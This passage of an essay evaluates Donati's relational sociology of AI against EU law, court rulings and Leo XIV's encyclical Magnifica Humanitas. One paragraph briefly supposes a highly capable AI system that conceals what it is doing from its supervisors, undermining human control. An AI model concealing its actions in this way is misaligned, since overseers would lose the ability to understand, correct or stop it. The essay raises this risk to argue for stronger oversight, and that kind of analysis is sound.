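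A court case about the delivery company Glovo supports his concern better. In *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell'algoritmo di Glovo*, De Petris (2024) discusses a ruling on a system that distributed work according to riders' ratings, which rewarded productivity and regular availability. The court found that the system indirectly discriminated against riders who were at a disadvantage because of family care, disability, religion or union membership, among other things. A rider who stayed home with a sick child could lose access to better work without anyone intending to punish him. This is close to what Donati means by a relational evil, although the court dealt with it using only anti-discrimination law.

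### Are ethical principles "wishful thinking"?

Donati considers three sets of principles. The EU's expert group on AI lists seven requirements, which include human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. The European robotics principles of 2016 include protection from harm, control over one's data and equal access to technology. A House of Lords committee proposed five principles in 2018, including that AI should serve the common good and should never have autonomous power to hurt or deceive people.

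He thinks all of these are important but says they risk being "wishful thinking", because they are difficult to implement without a clear anthropology, by which he means an account of what a human being is, and because they do not sufficiently consider the relational nature of persons. The first objection has some force. To protect the autonomy of Rosa, the care home resident, designers need to know whether she is autonomous when nobody interferes with her or when people around her help her decide. The second objection is somewhat unfair to the robotics principles, one of which opposes using technology in ways that promote the loss of social ties.

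Later EU law provides a partial test of his prediction. The AI Act of 2024 did not settle what a human being is, but it turned several of the expert group's requirements into legal duties, with fines for companies that break them. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used to manage workers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who must be able to disregard or override the system's output.

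No one knows yet whether these duties will work. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment. They also might not cover software like Ikea's. The Act lists systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, but the Ikea algorithm reportedly used customer flow and staffing. A lawyer could still argue that the algorithm affected the terms of employment, which the Act also mentions, but would first have to show that a preset scheduling formula counts as AI.

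The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) comes closer to Donati's rule on dismissal. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is little experience of it yet. It applies to digital labour platforms such as delivery services, so it would not help a shop worker like Ricutti.

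The directive also requires platforms to give workers a way to contact one another privately. Riders who rarely meet could use it to exchange advice or organise, so this requirement protects a relation between workers as well as each worker's rights. But a manager could approve a hundred dismissals in an afternoon without speaking to any of the riders and arguably still satisfy the rule about human decisions. Donati's relational diagnosis would go further than the directive by requiring someone to find out how the dismissals and ratings affected the riders' families and trust among the riders.

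But Donati proposes no penalties and no authority to enforce any of this. He does not say who could complain about damage to a relation, or what evidence they would need. If a robot's arrival led Rosa's daughter to visit less often, either woman might regret it, but it is unclear whom they could sue, or whether anyone would want a court to decide the matter. His method may be better suited to a care home's annual review than to a statute.

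He also gives no rule for conflicts between relations. If Ikea excused Ricutti from early shifts, they might fall to a colleague who also had children. Ricutti's relation with her son, the colleague's relations at home and the trust between the two women all count as relational goods, and a manager may be unable to protect them all. A discussion among everyone involved, as ODG recommends, could produce a fair exchange of shifts. If it did not, the manager would still need a principle for deciding whose family to put first.

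Highly capable AI would be a more serious problem for the method. Donati assumes that managers can recognise the cases an algorithm cannot handle and then correct the algorithm. Both assumptions may fail if a system understands the work better than its supervisors do or conceals what it is doing. He mentions the singularity, the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence and transform society, but only as part of the outlook behind his turbulent scenario. The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the loss of human control. ODG has no equivalent step, and the study of relations could not supply one by itself, because supervisors would first need technical means of finding out what the system was doing and stopping it.

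## How do his proposals relate to Catholic social teaching?

Catholic social teaching is the Church's doctrine on society, which starts from human dignity, the common good, solidarity and subsidiarity. Donati shares much of its vocabulary, but he writes as a sociologist, and his views on AI are not official positions of the Church or of the Academy he belongs to.

His 2021 chapter grew out of "Robotics, AI and Humanity", a conference that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences held in Vatican City on 16 and 17 May 2019. The organisers wanted to understand more fully how uses of AI in different fields connect, according to an announcement published by FIAMC, the world federation of Catholic doctors' associations. Some speakers addressed subjects other than relations. For example, VCDNP's *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* reports that Angela Kane, a disarmament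 expert, called for rules on autonomous weapons and on the political use of personal data.

The participants issued a concluding statement, and Archer co-edited the volume that followed. Its contributors, including Donati, take different positions. Most deny that robots can be persons, while a few ask whether something like electronic citizenship might be appropriate.

Leo XIV sets out the Church's own teaching on AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal papal letter. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican presented it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentazione della Lettera Enciclica “Magnifica Humanitas” del Santo Padre Leone XIV* (2026). The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the letter on workers that began modern Catholic social teaching. Two Vatican departments had already published a note on AI, *Antiqua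 et nova*, in January 2025, but an encyclical carries more authority, so *Magnifica Humanitas* is the better measure of how close Donati is to Church teaching.

### What Donati takes from *Laudato si'*

Donati begins his chapter with *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Francis proposed an "integral ecology", which treats environmental, economic and social problems together because everything is connected (§137). Donati adopts his claims that people cannot heal their relationship with nature without healing their relationships with each other (§119), and that the environmental and social crises are a single crisis (§139).

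Donati then goes further than Francis. He writes that science, technology and the economy are only parts of the social, so the social includes technology "and not vice versa". He cites §139 for this, but the inference is largely his own. He concludes that nobody can fix an economy run only for profit, or a politics driven by the pursuit of power (§198), by working solely within economics or technology. For example, if a town's teenagers spend their evenings alone online, a company might sell their parents an app that switches the phones off at nine. Donati would want to know where the teenagers could go at nine and who would be there.

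This is good advice about what to examine, but it doesn't mean every remedy must begin with relations. If a video service recommends violent clips to children, its engineers can stop it right away without first changing the children's friendships. Donati's point is stronger when the harm lies in how people have come to relate to one another, as with the empty evenings.

Donati also attributes two phrases, about balanced development and leaving no one behind, to §§2 and 4 of the encyclical. They seem to come from paragraphs 2 and 4 of the United Nations' 2030 Agenda instead. His argument does not depend on either phrase.

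### Why are good people not enough?

Donati thinks that traditional personalism relies too much on the hope that better people will heal relations. Personalism is a family of philosophies that give the person the highest value, and it has strongly influenced modern Catholic thought. Donati says that its traditional form locates what is human inside the individual, in the capacity to reflect and to choose what matters most, and assumes that the goodness of these capacities will spontaneously bring about the common good.

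Donati replies that good people can still produce relational evils. He makes the same objection to the Aristotelian view that a virtuous life serves the common good because human beings are social by nature. He argues that too much now comes between a person's character and its social effects. Even an association or movement that sincerely wants brotherhood may fail to produce it.

Twenty parish volunteers who visit elderly people might adopt a program that divides the visits fairly and sends each person a different visitor every week. After a year, the volunteers would be as generous as before, but no one in the parish would know any of the elderly people well. Urging the volunteers to be kinder would not help, because the problem is how the visits are arranged.

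Donati's dispute with Baker gives him another reason to redefine the human person through relations, since a definition based on inner reflection could include machines. In his view, a person is human, and becomes more so, "if and to the extent that she generates social relationships" that support relational goods.

Donati's criticism of personalism is too sweeping. The article cites no Catholic personalist, and Catholic teaching does not generally assume that good individuals are enough. Leo XIV quotes the Second Vatican Council's teaching that people discover their true selves only by giving themselves to others (§48). He also uses John Paul II's phrase "structures of sin" when he explains that economic and cultural systems can produce injustice almost automatically (§79).

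More seriously, the new definition, taken literally, makes a care home resident with advanced dementia less human than her nurse if she generates very few relationships of the kind Donati describes. Leo XIV rules this out by teaching that dignity does not depend on a person's abilities or choices (§50) and that no one has to earn it (§53). He distinguishes this "ontological" dignity, which belongs to everyone who exists, from the dignity of a person's conduct, living conditions or sense of her own worth, which can grow or shrink (§52).

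Donati probably means something similar, since he writes in the same article that every being deserves the respect due to its nature. His phrase "to the extent" would then refer to how far a person flourishes. But the relational definition would then describe a good human life without settling who counts as human, so it could not replace the older definition.

Donati also treats the common good as a relational good. Leo XIV comes close to this when he calls it a "plus" that arises from interaction and that adding up individual goods can't explain (§61). Leo starts, however, from the Council's definition of the common good as the social conditions that help groups and individuals reach fulfilment (§60). These conditions include clean water and honest courts, which benefit people who will never meet. Relational goods require mutual care, so they are only part of the common good in the Council's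 sense.

### Do dignity and the common good need a theological matrix?

In 2017 Corinne Cath and colleagues compared three reports on AI, from the White House, the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They complained that none of the reports described the kind of society to aim for. They recommended that policy steer AI towards the public good and that designers use human dignity as a guide. Donati answers that neither the public good nor human dignity can guide AI without a theological matrix, his term for the symbols through which a culture understands ultimate realities.

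Donati's argument starts from the meaning of dignity. Recognising a being's dignity means recognising that it deserves respect because of what it is. No definition a society adopts, in law or elsewhere, fully captures this, so dignity must refer to something that society did not make. Donati calls this "transcendent transcendence". He contrasts it with "immanent transcendence", meaning whatever emerges from social life and goes beyond the individuals in it, such as a friendship. People need symbols to relate the two, and a theological matrix supplies them. Without such a matrix, he says, proposals for a good society are reduced to abstract moral and legal notions.

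The core of the argument is sound. Suppose a parliament changed the law so that dignity no longer covered people in a permanent coma, and hospitals then let a program reassign those patients' beds. If the law alone defined dignity, nobody could claim that the parliament was wrong about it, and most people would want to be able to claim that. But a secular philosopher can claim it too, by holding that some moral truths depend on neither legislation nor God.

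Giannini (2026), who teaches the ethics of AI in Naples, presents a secular view in *La macchina mutevole e l'uomo* that is particularly awkward for Donati. Giannini writes that nobody needs to assume a sacred origin to understand what is distinctive about human beings. In this account, they are living things that learned to turn their fragility into bonds, their limits into language and their exposure into cooperation. The account is as relational as Donati's but includes nothing supernatural. Public policy doesn't require agreement on foundations either. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, affirms everyone's dignity without mentioning God.

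Donati replies that "theological" refers to the symbolic code about ultimate realities that underlies every great culture, not to the dogmas of any particular faith. He treats theology here "purely as a symbolic cultural matrix" and says that all sociologies have one, including those of Marx and Durkheim. He also doesn't think that religion directly causes good relations. In his view, a couple's love has its own causes, and the matrix gives it its deeper meaning.

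The idea that every culture and every sociology has a matrix answers the charge that Donati wants to impose a creed, but it weakens the claim that dignity needs one. If the idea is right, Giannini has a matrix too, as does anyone else who defends dignity on secular grounds. The claim about dignity would then be true but would exclude nobody.

Donati wants to exclude some views, including Luciano Floridi's description of the human being as nature's "beautiful glitch". In the 2021 chapter, he objects that this description turns a being with a purpose in God's project into a random product of evolution. He also insists that dignity involves a reality society did not produce. A cultural code cannot guarantee that such a reality exists, because the code is a product of society and a sociologist can describe it without deciding whether it is true. Donati therefore also needs to argue that respect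 for dignity survives only where people believe in such a reality. He comes closest when he says that shared faith and personal relations are in crisis together because both have lost reciprocity. But he offers no data, and a decline in both would not show that either depends on the other.

Leo XIV is more openly religious than Donati, but he leaves more room for agreement with nonbelievers. He grounds dignity in the love of the triune God (§§48–53). He also repeats Francis's view that reason can discover universal values by examining human nature (§56), and someone who rejects his theology can still accept that argument. Like Donati, he fears that if rights lack a foundation, those in power may one day deny even the ones that seem untouchable now.

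### How close is Donati to *Magnifica humanitas*?

Donati's main texts on AI predate the encyclical, and he has apparently not commented on it. Agreement between the two does not by itself show that he influenced it. Both draw on older sources, including *Laudato si'* and the theologian Romano Guardini. Donati uses Guardini's theory of polar opposites, and Leo XIV quotes Guardini's warning that modern people have not learned to use power well (§93).

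Donati's proposals and Catholic social teaching agree most about relations. Leo XIV says that when efficiency becomes the measure of everything, people start to see themselves as projects to optimise, although they are persons "called to relationship and communion" (§112). He distinguishes technology that serves a relational vision of the human being from technology that promises salvation by removing human limits (§117). He also says that one must examine the vision of the person and society built into a system, as well as the purposes people use it for (§104). This resembles Donati's demand to look at the relations a technology assumes as well as those it produces.

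However, Donati and Leo XIV use some of the same terms differently, which can mislead readers. For Donati, hybridisation is a process that may turn out well or badly. The encyclical uses the word for the posthumanist ambition to merge humans, machines and the environment (§116). Donati also says that a person goes beyond herself in her relations with other people, while Leo XIV says that she does so through God's grace (§§127–128), which sociology cannot observe.

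The encyclical is more specific than Donati about what AI lacks. Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships, do not know from within what friendship is, and have no moral conscience (§99). Donati's case against friendship with robots needs a list of this kind. But the pope states it more confidently than his previous paragraph allows. He says there that claims about AI quickly go out of date and that even developers do not know how the systems represent things internally (§98). It is easy to accept that a chatbot has no body, but harder to settle whether it could have experiences if nobody understands how it works.

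Leo XIV accepts that simulated advice and affection can be "genuinely helpful", but he warns that users may gradually lose the desire for human company. He thinks this is a greater danger than mistaking the machine for a person (§100). Donati's criterion would lead to the same worry, but the pope describes more exactly how the harm might happen. Researchers could test his account by following users over several years.

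Donati and Leo XIV differ most about power. Donati warns in passing of a society in which a few command and the masses become "scrap", but he mostly attributes the advance of digital technology to a cultural code, the Digital Technological Matrix. Leo XIV points to the large companies that control platforms, data and computing power (§95). He argues that giving AI better values is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few" (§107), and suggests managing data as a shared good (§108). Regulators can act on Leo's diagnosis because they can impose rules on companies but not on a cultural code.

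Leo XIV also applies subsidiarity to these companies. Under this principle, larger bodies should support smaller ones, such as families and associations, without taking over what they can do themselves. Catholics have often invoked it against an overbearing state. In the digital world, he says, the companies that set the conditions of everyday life have replaced the state as the highest level (§71). They should accept independent checks, explain their algorithms and give people a way to challenge decisions. States still have to guarantee fair rules (§72), and communities should be able to make choices and corrections themselves, not just monitor standards set by others (§109).

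Donati worked on subsidiarity with Archer for the Academy in 2008, yet neither his 2019 article nor his 2021 chapter on AI uses the principle. It would have helped him say who decides when the partners in design disagree. A manufacturer might, for example, update its care robots so that they read residents' letters aloud by default. Under subsidiarity, the residents, their families and the staff would decide whether to keep the change. The manufacturer would have to let them reverse it, and the state would step in if the manufacturer refused. The principle would not settle a disagreement between a resident who liked the new setting and a daughter who wanted to read the letters herself.

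Leo XIV is also clearer than Donati about accountability. He wants responsibilities defined at every stage, from design to use, so that people know who must justify a decision and remedy the harm (§105). Donati's "distributed responsibility" offers no such safeguard. The pope adds that abstract ethics is not enough without strong laws and independent oversight, and that societies may sometimes need to adopt AI more slowly (§106). Where algorithms affect credit, hiring or access to services, he says people must be able to understand and contest the decisions (§164).

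His strictest demands concern war. Humans must keep effective control of any decision to use lethal force, and investigators must be able to reconstruct how the decision was made (§200). Donati's chapter does not discuss weapons, and his criterion would need a separate rule for them, because an autonomous weapon might well strengthen trust within the unit that used it even as it killed other people.

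Donati's approach is more useful where the encyclical is general. Leo XIV fears a world in which "human bonds fray" (§129), but does not explain how an employer or a care home could tell when this is happening. He asks firms that automate to take verifiable measures to protect jobs, retraining and workers' participation (§156). A firm could do all this and still end up with colleagues who no longer help one another because each now asks the software. Donati's method of observing and diagnosing relations would at least give the firm a reason to check whether this is happening. The pope says the Church needs the social sciences when it applies its principles to complex situations (§23).
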